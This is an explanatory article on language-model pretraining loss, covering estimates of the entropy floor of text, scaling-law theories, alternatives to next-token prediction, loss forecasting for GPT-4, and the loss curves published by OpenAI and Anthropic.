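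Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the top one, so a second experiment tried to estimate people's loss. Because nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants saw two candidates, one from the real text and one from GPT-2 Small, and chose one of 11 probabilities that a given candidate was the real one. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much probability people would have given to the correct token. By this estimate, people had a higher loss than GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters.

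The first result is more reliable. The second depends on people giving well-calibrated probabilities, which they are bad at, and some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Tokens are also an unnatural unit for people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy narrowed considerably, though they couldn't tell whether this was because the tokens were more familiar or because the filter removed rare names that models had learned.

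An earlier, often repeated comparison put people well ahead of GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human some sentences looked. The figure came from fitting a curve to the ratings for much weaker models and extending it far beyond the data.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects that the models may have outperformed people by storing more general knowledge than any person has. That objection is relevant to whether models understand language better than people do, but not to how low the loss can go, because a model can lower its loss by knowing more facts.

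Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A writer needs only one good continuation, but a model has to estimate the probability of every possible one, for every author, subject and format on the web. And the writer knows things that the model has to infer from context, such as what happened next or whose name is coming up. So there is no reason for the loss to level off at human performance.

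### Estimates of the floor

Shannon made the first serious estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. A person guessed each letter of an English text in turn, trying until they got it right. An identical guesser could rebuild the text from the list of guess counts ("1, 1, 4, 1, 2..."), so the list contains the same information as the text, and its statistics put limits on the entropy. With 100 letters of context, Shannon got a range of about 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as about 1 bit per character, which makes printed English roughly 80% redundant.

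Only the upper figure is safe. Shannon's formula for the lower one assumes an ideal guesser, and people are evidently far from ideal.

Language models now make these guesses. Since the divergence can't be negative, a model's average loss on new text is an upper limit on the entropy. Zhong and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 925 stories from Reddit and got 2.56 nats per token, again about 1 bit per character. The figure was lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry.

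They also tried to calculate the entropy from the structure of stories, without using next-token probabilities. A language model split each story into a few coherent chunks, split those chunks into smaller ones, and continued down to single tokens. The chunk sizes looked much like those from random splitting into at most four parts, and the entropy of that random process is about 2.5 nats per token. This is strikingly close to 2.56, but the match is hard to interpret because 2.56 is one model's loss. A better model would presumably score lower on the same stories, and the two numbers would no longer match.

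A model's loss can't show how low the loss can go, because a high loss could mean either that the text is unpredictable or that the model predicts it badly. Estimates of the floor therefore rely on extrapolation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended the trend in public models' losses on educational web text, with 512 bytes of context, and estimated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model they tested, Kimi K2, had reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, only 7% of Kimi K2's loss on this text could still be removed.

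Their analysis of web text from August 2026 shows how shaky such a number is. They took 28 sets of models from five families, assumed that all shared the same floor, and looked for the floor that best fitted the way losses fell with size. (The paper reports these figures in nats; they are in bits here.)

| Web text from August 2026 | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Lowest floor compatible with the fit | 0.375 |
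| Best-fitting floor | 0.458 |
| Loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model | 0.481 |
| Highest floor compatible with the fit | 0.508 |

A real model had already gone below the top of the range, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off at 0.481. The remaining range is still so wide that DeepSeek's model could be practically at the floor, or 22% of its loss could be removable. They call this uncertainty the paper's most important limitation. DeepSeek's loss is well below Shannon's lower figure of 0.6, although the comparison is loose because the model had up to 1,024 tokens of context and web pages contain a lot of boilerplate.

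The same paper describes a way to show that a model's loss is above the floor without knowing where the floor is, by pooling the predictions of several models trained with the same recipe but different random starting points. Three models with 9.7 billion parameters each had an average loss of 0.644 bits per byte on the August text, and their pooled predictions had a loss of 0.628. Both losses were measured on the same text, so its unpredictability can't explain the difference, and at least 0.016 bits per byte of the average model's loss was removable. The removable part could be larger, because pooling can't correct errors that all three models share.

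### Does code have a floor near zero?

Code should have a lower floor than prose because programming languages have strict rules and programmers repeat themselves a lot. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that the floor is zero. They trained 117 models on code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens, and fitted two formulas to the results. The Chinchilla form gave a floor of 0.2193, with exponents of about 0.49 for model size and 0.30 for data. The Farseer form, which lets the benefit of extra data depend on the size of the model, gave a floor of zero.

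Farseer described the 117 runs better than the Chinchilla form did, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. The difference was larger in a test on three bigger training runs. For the best of these, with 2.27 billion parameters and 341 billion tokens, Farseer predicted a loss of 0.2535 and the Chinchilla form predicted 0.2623. The actual loss was 0.2538.

This is good evidence that 0.2193 is too high, but weak evidence for zero. Farseer has no constant term. With unlimited data, the fitted formula reduces to

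$$L(N) = e^{-0.0047\,N^{0.239} - 0.8188},$$

which goes to zero as $N$ grows simply because the first coefficient is negative. For a model with a trillion parameters it gives about 0.014, which corresponds to a typical probability of nearly 99% for every correct token. The experiments stopped at a few billion parameters, so they can't test this.

We can also argue from first principles that the floor is above zero. Majumdar (2026) points out in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that many different programs meet the same specification, differing in variable names, formatting and choice of algorithm. Even a perfect predictor given the exact specification often couldn't predict with certainty whether the programmer had written "total" or "sum". So the entropy of code as a sequence of tokens is above zero by some unknown amount, even where a test can settle whether the code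 is correct.

### Why a power law?

The scaling laws describe how the loss falls but don't explain why. The excess over the floor shrinks as a power law, so the same proportional increase in resources always removes the same fraction of what is left. The loss can therefore always be reduced further, but each reduction of the same size takes more resources than the last. If the excess had shrunk exponentially instead, a few rounds of scaling would have removed nearly all of it.

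Most explanations start from the data. Language contains a few very common patterns and many rare ones, and a model learns the common ones first. If the frequencies of the patterns follow a power law, the remaining loss does too.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) turns this general idea into a testable prediction, using two measurable properties of a text collection. The first is how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as the context grows. With $n$ tokens of context, the entropy is above its final value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. When the tokens are $n$ positions apart, the strength of the link is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$.

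A model can learn a link only if it stands out from chance coincidences in the training data. With $P$ training tokens, the chance coincidences have a size of about $P^{-1/2}$. Links are therefore detectable up to the distance at which $n^{-\beta} = P^{-1/2}$, or

$$n^* = P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

More data thus lets the model make use of more context. If it uses everything within that distance well, its excess loss is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which gives

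$$L - L_{\text{floor}} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

For example, if $\beta$ were 1, a hundred times as much data would make the usable context ten times as long. The excess loss would then fall by about half if $\gamma = 0.325$, the value for a collection of simple children's stories.

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents for the children's stories and for a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained models on each. The slopes of the loss curves matched the predictions well, with nothing adjusted to make them fit. However, both datasets are small, and the theory covers only cases where the amount of data limits performance. It also assumes that the model quickly learns whatever the data allow it to learn, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for shallow networks.

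Liu and colleagues put the cause in the output layer instead. Their $-1/3$ law follows from a short calculation. To give a token a probability near 1, the softmax needs large differences between logits. Write $s$ for the overall scale of the logits. When the true probabilities are sharply peaked, the excess loss is proportional to $1/s$ over the middle part of training, so its slope is proportional to $1/s^2$. Gradient descent increases $s$ at a rate proportional to the slope:

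$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{s^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \propto t^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - L_{\text{floor}} \propto t^{-1/3}.$$

This doesn't depend on the patterns in the text, as long as the probabilities are peaked enough. To check that they are, Liu and colleagues used 1.69 nats, a figure from the 2022 scaling law, as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Random logits would need a standard deviation of at least 6.87 to give an entropy that low, which is above the value of around 4.55 where the power law should set in.

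In the Pythia models, the logits at first grew about as fast as the theory predicts and then stopped growing, but the loss kept falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights changing direction instead of getting larger, but they have only an informal argument that this should give the same exponent.

With a different kind of text, the exponent should change with the text's statistics under the first theory but stay near one third under the second. Both could be right in their own setting, though, because they describe different experiments. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the amount of data and used models large enough for size not to matter, whereas Liu and colleagues followed single models as training went on. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.28 for data doesn't decide between the two theories. A better optimiser or a redesigned output layer might speed up training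 if the output layer causes the slowdown, but these changes would help much less if the statistics of language cause it.

Majumdar derives power laws in a third way, from how strongly the tokens of an output depend on one another. In this theory, only the larger of the size and data penalties counts, whereas the Chinchilla formula adds them together. A model that is too small would then gain almost nothing from more data. Luo and colleagues' runs on code look more like the Chinchilla formula, since more data lowered the loss at every model size they tried, and a larger model lowered it for every amount of data.

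It is also possible that the loss as a whole doesn't follow a power law. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, sorted a model's predictions by the rank of the correct token: first choice, second choice and so on. Let $p_e$ be the share of tokens at rank $e$, and $Q_e$ the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token in those cases. Let $C$ be the sum of all the $Q_e$, and $q_e = Q_e / C$. Then the split into entropy and divergence works for ranks as well:

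$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_e p_e \ln p_e}_{\text{error-entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_e p_e \ln \frac{p_e}{q_e}}_{\text{self-alignment}} - \underbrace{\ln C}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The error-entropy depends only on how the model ranks the tokens, and it is zero if the correct token always comes first. The other two terms depend on the probabilities attached to the ranks. Across 32 models spanning five orders of magnitude in size, only the error-entropy followed a clean power law, while the other two terms showed no consistent trend with size.

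In small models, the error-entropy makes up most of the loss, so the total looks like a power law too. Its share shrinks as models grow, and Yan and colleagues argue that this is why the loss of very large models falls more slowly than a simple power law predicts. An ordinary floor would also bend the curve this way, as it did with the exponents of 2020, so we can't tell from the slowdown alone which explanation is right.

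## Why did next-token prediction become the dominant recipe?

Many training objectives are continuous and hard to exhaust. Next-token prediction became the standard largely because it uses text and hardware very efficiently, and because developers can forecast the result of a huge training run from small ones.

### Free labels and parallel training

Next-token prediction doesn't need people to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore contains about 1,000 training examples. A conventional image classifier, by contrast, needs a person to label every picture, and each picture yields one label. People still have to choose and filter the text, but they can do that for whole websites at a time.

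The Transformer lets developers train on all these examples at once. Most earlier neural language models were recurrent networks, which also predicted the next token but had to process the text in order because each step used the result of the previous one. A Transformer processes all positions in parallel, and a *causal mask* stops each position from using later tokens. For example, the model predicts token 500 from only the first 499, even though the whole document is in the chip's memory. No prediction has to wait for another because each uses the real text, not the model's earlier guesses.

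Writing text is much slower. A model that writes 1,000 tokens normally needs about 1,000 passes through the network, one after another, while a single pass is enough to score a document of the same length. (Reinforcement learning pays this price, because the model has to write an answer before anyone can reward it.)

### One objective for many tasks

Working one token at a time sounds shortsighted, but it loses no information about the text as a whole. By the chain rule of probability,

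$$p(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

so a model with the right probability for every next token also has the right probability for every complete text. Lowering the next-token loss is the same as making the training documents more probable. The trained model can also write straight away, by sampling a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

The same objective covers most tasks that people do in writing. Predicting the next word after "The French for 'cheese' is" requires a translation, and predicting the last line of a worked arithmetic exercise requires the answer. Getting these right lowers the loss, so the model learns some French and some arithmetic without a separate dataset or score for either. Pachocki describes the varied methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from this one process.

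OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has some evidence for this. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a range of exams designed for people, without training it specifically for those exams. On the multiple-choice questions, the base model did as well on average as the version trained with reinforcement learning from human ratings. That was before developers used reinforcement learning heavily to teach reasoning, so the result would probably be different today.

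### Masked prediction

The main early alternative to next-token prediction was to hide some of the tokens and train the model to fill them in from the text on both sides. Google's BERT, published in 2018, hid about 15% of them. The text after a gap helps the model fill it. In "The train was late because ___ blocked the line", the last three words make "snow" much easier to guess. Models trained this way represent the meaning of a finished text well, which makes them useful for search and classification.

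However, only the hidden tokens contribute to the loss, so a 1,000-token document gives about 150 predictions per pass instead of 1,000. Hiding more tokens gives more predictions but leaves less context for each. The model is also poorly suited to generating text, because it fills each gap separately. If two neighbouring gaps could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", it may well produce "New Angeles". Next-token prediction avoids this by choosing the second word after seeing the first. *NITP* (2026) calls next-token prediction the dominant pretraining paradigm for large language models.

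### Multi-token prediction

*Multi-token prediction* keeps the standard next-token objective and adds extra output layers, called heads, that predict the token after next and sometimes several more. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek-V3 and MiMo among the projects that built it into pretraining, while other developers add heads to a model they have already trained. The heads also make models faster to run, because they draft a few tokens ahead and the main model checks the whole draft in one parallel pass, a technique called speculative decoding.

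The benefit seems to depend on size. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean language model, compared the two objectives on a small model under identical conditions, using 60 billion tokens of English web text. The model did better with plain next-token prediction. The report suggests that small models may struggle with the harder task, and notes that large developers train on trillions of tokens.

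The method may also have been held back by a flaw that Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, found in its gradient. Take a head that predicts two tokens ahead, and write $h_k$ for its probability for token $k$. Write $q_k$ for the model's ordinary next-token probability, which it computes one position later, when it has seen the token in between. With $y_k$ again equal to 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise, the head's gradient splits into two parts:

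$$h_k - y_k = (h_k - q_k) + (q_k - y_k).$$

The term $h_k - q_k$ pulls the head towards a better-informed prediction. The term $q_k - y_k$ is the error of the ordinary next-token prediction. If that prediction is well calibrated, this error roughly averages out over many texts, but it is large for any single token. For example, after "The train was late", the head might give "snow" a probability of 0.03 as the second word ahead. After the model sees "because", its ordinary prediction gives "snow" 0.10, as before. If the next word is in fact "snow", the head's gradient for it is $-0.97$, of which $-0.07$ is useful and $-0.90$ is mostly noise.

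Teoh found that this noise interferes with both kinds of prediction, and that the interference increases as models grow. Changing one line of code removes the noise. The corrected method gave lower next-token perplexity and faster drafting at every size tested, but the tests covered only models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to repair damaged text. In the most common version, the training algorithm hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the rest. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several passes. It can fill in many tokens in each pass, so it may need far fewer passes than a model that writes one token at a time.

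Diffusion models have needed much more training computation than next-token models to reach the same likelihood. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) collects estimates of the gap. An influential 2025 study put it at 16 times for the version that hides tokens. Later studies found 23 times for a version that swaps tokens for random ones and 20 times for one that adds continuous noise. Given the slope of the Chinchilla law, a 16-fold gap would leave a diffusion model about 1.5 times as far above the floor as a next-token model trained with the same computation. A likely reason for the gap is that a diffusion model has to learn to predict tokens from every possible combination of the others, not just from left to right.

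That handicap may be shrinking. *Revisiting* reports substantially lowering the 16-fold figure, and says it is the first to do so. When text is scarce and developers train on the same documents many times, diffusion models also eventually overtake next-token models, presumably because each pass hides different tokens and so gives the model new predictions to make.

### Predicting an internal representation

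The most radical alternative is the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. One network turns the visible part of the input into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the hidden part. Instead of predicting tokens, the model learns to predict the second list from the first. The loss is the distance between the predicted list and the actual one.

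This approach is attractive because the representation can leave out unpredictable details. A video model doesn't need to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, and a code model might not need to predict whether the programmer wrote "total" or "sum". But a model can easily minimize the loss without learning anything, because every prediction is perfect if both networks always output the same list of numbers. Designers have to add something to prevent this *collapse*. Even then, the targets change as the networks learn, so a falling loss may just mean that the targets have become easier to predict.

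JEPA's best-known results are in images and video. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video, a serious effort but small by the standards of frontier language models. *NITP* applies a related idea to language by training a model to predict a representation of the next token's meaning in addition to the token itself.

| Objective | What the model predicts | Main drawback compared with next-token prediction |
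|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | Hidden tokens, from both sides | Few predictions per pass, awkward for writing |
| Multi-token prediction | The next token and some after it | Little or no benefit in small models |
| Diffusion | Hidden or altered tokens, in any order | 16 to 23 times the computation in earlier studies |
| JEPA | A representation of the hidden part | Can collapse, and no direct way to write text |

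All of these are continuous losses that developers lower by gradient descent, and none has a level at which the task counts as done. Their lowest achievable values differ, since predicting a token from the text on both sides is easier than predicting it from one side, and predicting two tokens ahead is harder than predicting the next one. But nobody knows those values either. If one of these objectives replaced next-token prediction, developers would still be training on a score that they could always try to lower.

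Next-token prediction's lead is probably partly self-reinforcing. Engineers have worked for years on software and chips for exactly this computation, and one advantage Teoh claims for the corrected method is that it runs on the standard code for the next-token loss. A rival method that needs new software or chips has to be enough of an improvement to justify building them.

### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss

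A developer can try thousands of settings on a small model, but a run that occupies a whole data centre for months may happen only once. OpenAI therefore made predictability a large focus of the GPT-4 project, developing training methods that behaved the same way at very different scales and then testing them with a forecast.

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with GPT-4's methods, the largest using no more than a ten-thousandth of its computation. It measured their loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data, and fitted

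$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, $c$ is the irreducible loss, and $b$ is negative. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run began, without using any partial results. The final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

As an invented example of such a forecast, suppose three small runs use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the planned computation, and their losses are 1.796, 1.632 and 1.502. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.164 and the second by 0.130, which is 79% as much. If the pattern holds, the remaining four tenfold increases will lower it by 0.103, 0.082, 0.065 and 0.052, for a final loss of 1.20. A power law with no floor, drawn through the last two runs, would give 1.08. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the floor, which small runs don't determine well.

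OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures across different amounts of computation. It also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. For a suitable group of problems, it found roughly

$$-\,\mathbb{E}[\ln(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where the average is over problems and $\alpha$ and $k$ are positive constants. If more computation halved the left-hand side from 1.4 to 0.7, the typical pass rate would rise from 25% to 50%. Another halving would take it to 70%, so the formula respects the ceiling of 100%.

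These forecasts used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method also works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate from. It therefore can't forecast new abilities, which are the ones a developer would most like to forecast.

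### How small experiments shape large models

Developers now use small runs to settle most of the recipe. To choose the size of a model, they fix a computing budget and train several models on it, giving the smaller ones more text. Plotted against model size, the losses form a U-shaped curve, because models that are too small can't absorb the text and models that are too large don't see enough of it. Developers repeat this at several budgets to see how the best size grows, then extrapolate to the planned run.

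As a rule of thumb, training takes $6ND$ operations (FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication) for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the tokens, and took about $6 \times 10^{23}$. The 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, so most of the difference came from a better split of similar compute between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla also takes less compute to run because it is smaller.

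Developers pay to run a model for customers and in reinforcement learning as well as to train it, so they no longer aim for the lowest loss per unit of training computation. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models may be trained on up to 100 times as much text as would be optimal if only training computation mattered. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while Microsoft AI's model was trained on about 860 for each parameter in use at any one time.

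Developers compare designs or datasets by training a small model with each and measuring its held-out loss. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Benchmarks are much less precise for comparing small models. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score two points too high or too low by chance, which hides the small gains that most changes bring. A loss averages over millions of tokens, so it can show these gains clearly.

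Small runs can also mislead, because some ideas help only in big models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A developer who tested it only at the smaller scale might not bother with it. Likewise, anyone who relied on KORMo's comparison would have rejected multi-token prediction. Running each experiment at several sizes helps developers see whether an advantage grows or fades with scale, but it takes more compute and still involves extrapolation.

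### Did the gains come from data or algorithms?

An *efficiency gain* is the factor by which a better recipe reduces the computation needed for the same result. Davidson guesses that companies measure it by using last year's scaling curve to estimate how much computation the old recipe would have needed to match their new model's performance. If the new model used $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs and the old recipe would have needed $10^{26}$, the gain is about 3.

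With this method, the measured gain includes the benefit of the new recipe working better at a larger scale. Davidson proposes also testing the new recipe at last year's scale, which lowers the gain to 2.5 in the same invented example. The two figures differ only modestly if a company measures every few months, since its computation doesn't grow much in between.

Patel and Han tried to separate the contribution of data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models with different combinations of the two. The recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, differed in network design, optimiser and other settings. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger set of pages that a trained classifier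 had picked as the most useful.

At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, as adding a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, slightly less than doubling each year.

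Patel and Han compared their models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They didn't use loss because a held-out text that resembles one of the training collections would favour models trained on that collection. Using benchmarks made the results noisier, so they trained repeated copies to compensate.

The main limit is scale, since Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as much computation as the largest of these runs. Small models have little capacity to spare for bad text, so selecting text carefully probably helps them more. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because a strict filter leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. Patel and Han also think that efficiency gains understate the value of the work on models, because much of it made larger runs possible by keeping training stable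 or fitting it into memory. They didn't test synthetic data (text written by other models), which frontier developers use widely.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in frontier models' capabilities over the past few years. He says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs each, in many cases much less, and thinks a developer might even be able to stay at the frontier without a single run exceeding that figure. He still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

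*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models used more.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people use "algorithmic progress" in different ways. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes data quality and training techniques in the term, along with algorithms in the narrow sense. If Kaplan uses it the same way, better data could account for most of the algorithmic progress at Anthropic too, though nothing published so far settles whether it does.

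A changing recipe also limits what scaling laws can forecast. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 worked because the company trained the small models in the same way as the large one. The forecast couldn't have shown what a better method would achieve a few years later. OpenAI's published losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. Raschka would like to see these losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Without that, outsiders can't tell how much of the faster decline came from bigger training runs rather than better methods.

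### What predictability is worth

Chips and data centres take years to order and build, so developers have to commit the money long before they can train the model that will use them. A scaling law makes this investment much less risky technically. Before paying for ten times the computation, a developer can estimate the loss it will get, and small runs will reveal many of the mistakes that could ruin a large one. The curve also predicts that more computation will always lower the loss. If the metric had a known endpoint, developers would have a reason to stop buying once they expected to reach it.

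Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending started higher and has been tripling each year, and Epoch AI puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Capital spending on AI across all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year, though Epoch AI estimates that most AI computation probably doesn't go to frontier developers' models.

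To turn a forecast of loss into a forecast of revenue, however, an investor has to know what abilities a lower loss will bring, what customers will pay for them, and how much of that money competitors will take. If several developers can buy the same improvement, competition may force them to pass most of its value on to customers as lower prices.

Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its products improved a great deal through post-training and reasoning. The loss curve alone would not have shown this progress. The same post quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's HumanEval forecasts are a partial exception, but they covered only problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

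The scaling laws also describe the return on a single training run, and much of the money is spent on other things. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its filing for its stock market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of this went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research includes the search for better recipes as well as the final training runs, and no published curve shows how much improvement another billion dollars of experiments will bring.

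Investors have been willing to fund financial losses. Reported projections for 2025, used in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, showed Anthropic spending about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on training, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Downing reports that Claude now brings in enough to cover the cost of serving it, but the company has also signed chip contracts worth $800 billion. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, nevertheless concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier computing.

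It is hard to know how much the loss curves persuaded these investors. The general scaling laws have been public since 2020, and the curve behind GPT-4's forecast since 2023. But OpenAI and Anthropic published the loss trends across their successive models only in late 2026, after most of this money was committed. The detailed forecasts probably mattered more to managers inside the companies, who had to decide how much computation to order, than to outside investors, who could see products and sales.

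## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

When a developer trains several models in the same way on the same kind of text, the one with the lowest loss tends to be the best at most tasks. Loss is a much weaker guide to capability when comparing models from different years or companies, largely because it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining.

### The published loss curves

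OpenAI's chart of 13 models is the longest public record of a frontier developer's loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures: a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models, all on the company's own code. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, and it is 47% for a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76. Small gains per token multiply along a text, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes an average 100-token stretch of the code about 3 million times as probable.

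According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that advances in reasoning and cybersecurity also came with lower losses. He thinks the loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Raschka is struck by how closely the loss still tracks the performance people perceive, even though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

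According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss changed little for nearly three years, then started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there is a large gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the chart that meet in February 2026. On these lines, the loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

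Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, depending on how one fits the trend. The exact speed-up is uncertain because the second line is fitted to only a few models. METR left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the fit.

Anthropic's curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports a large drop in loss for the November model. Each company measured its loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. METR's researchers found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's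 loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI may simply have released two years of delayed progress at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw considers it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once the engineers had solved that, they could apply everything their colleagues had learned in the meantime and use a stock of computing power that had outgrown their training runs. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another very large run. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks it is the explanation to beat and that METR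 should have discussed it.

OpenAI's figures give gw some support, because GPT-5.5 (2026) had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 (early 2025). Part of the steep fall therefore only returned the loss to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. The break also looks smaller over a longer period. If the model at 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, roughly twice the earlier rate that METR found and a quarter of the later one.

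Another possibility is that AI models have started to speed up the research. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. But most of that effect would come after the break in the curve.

If gw is right, the decline should slow again once OpenAI has cleared its backlog, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. Anthropic's curve is some evidence that a backlog at OpenAI doesn't fully explain the faster decline, because Anthropic's loss had kept falling and its decline still seems to have sped up. But the break in Anthropic's curve is faint, and bigger training runs could also have caused it.

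### Could the break come from the measurement?

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distort the chart. If the new, larger vocabulary split the code into 1% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by 1%, or about 0.009, even if the model predicted the code equally well. That is more than the difference between GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and GPT-4o's of 0.904. If the chart doesn't correct for this, it might hide some real progress in 2024. The tokenizer change could hardly explain the much larger fall that began two years later.

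The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the broader possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data. With so little data, a few repetitive files could move the average.

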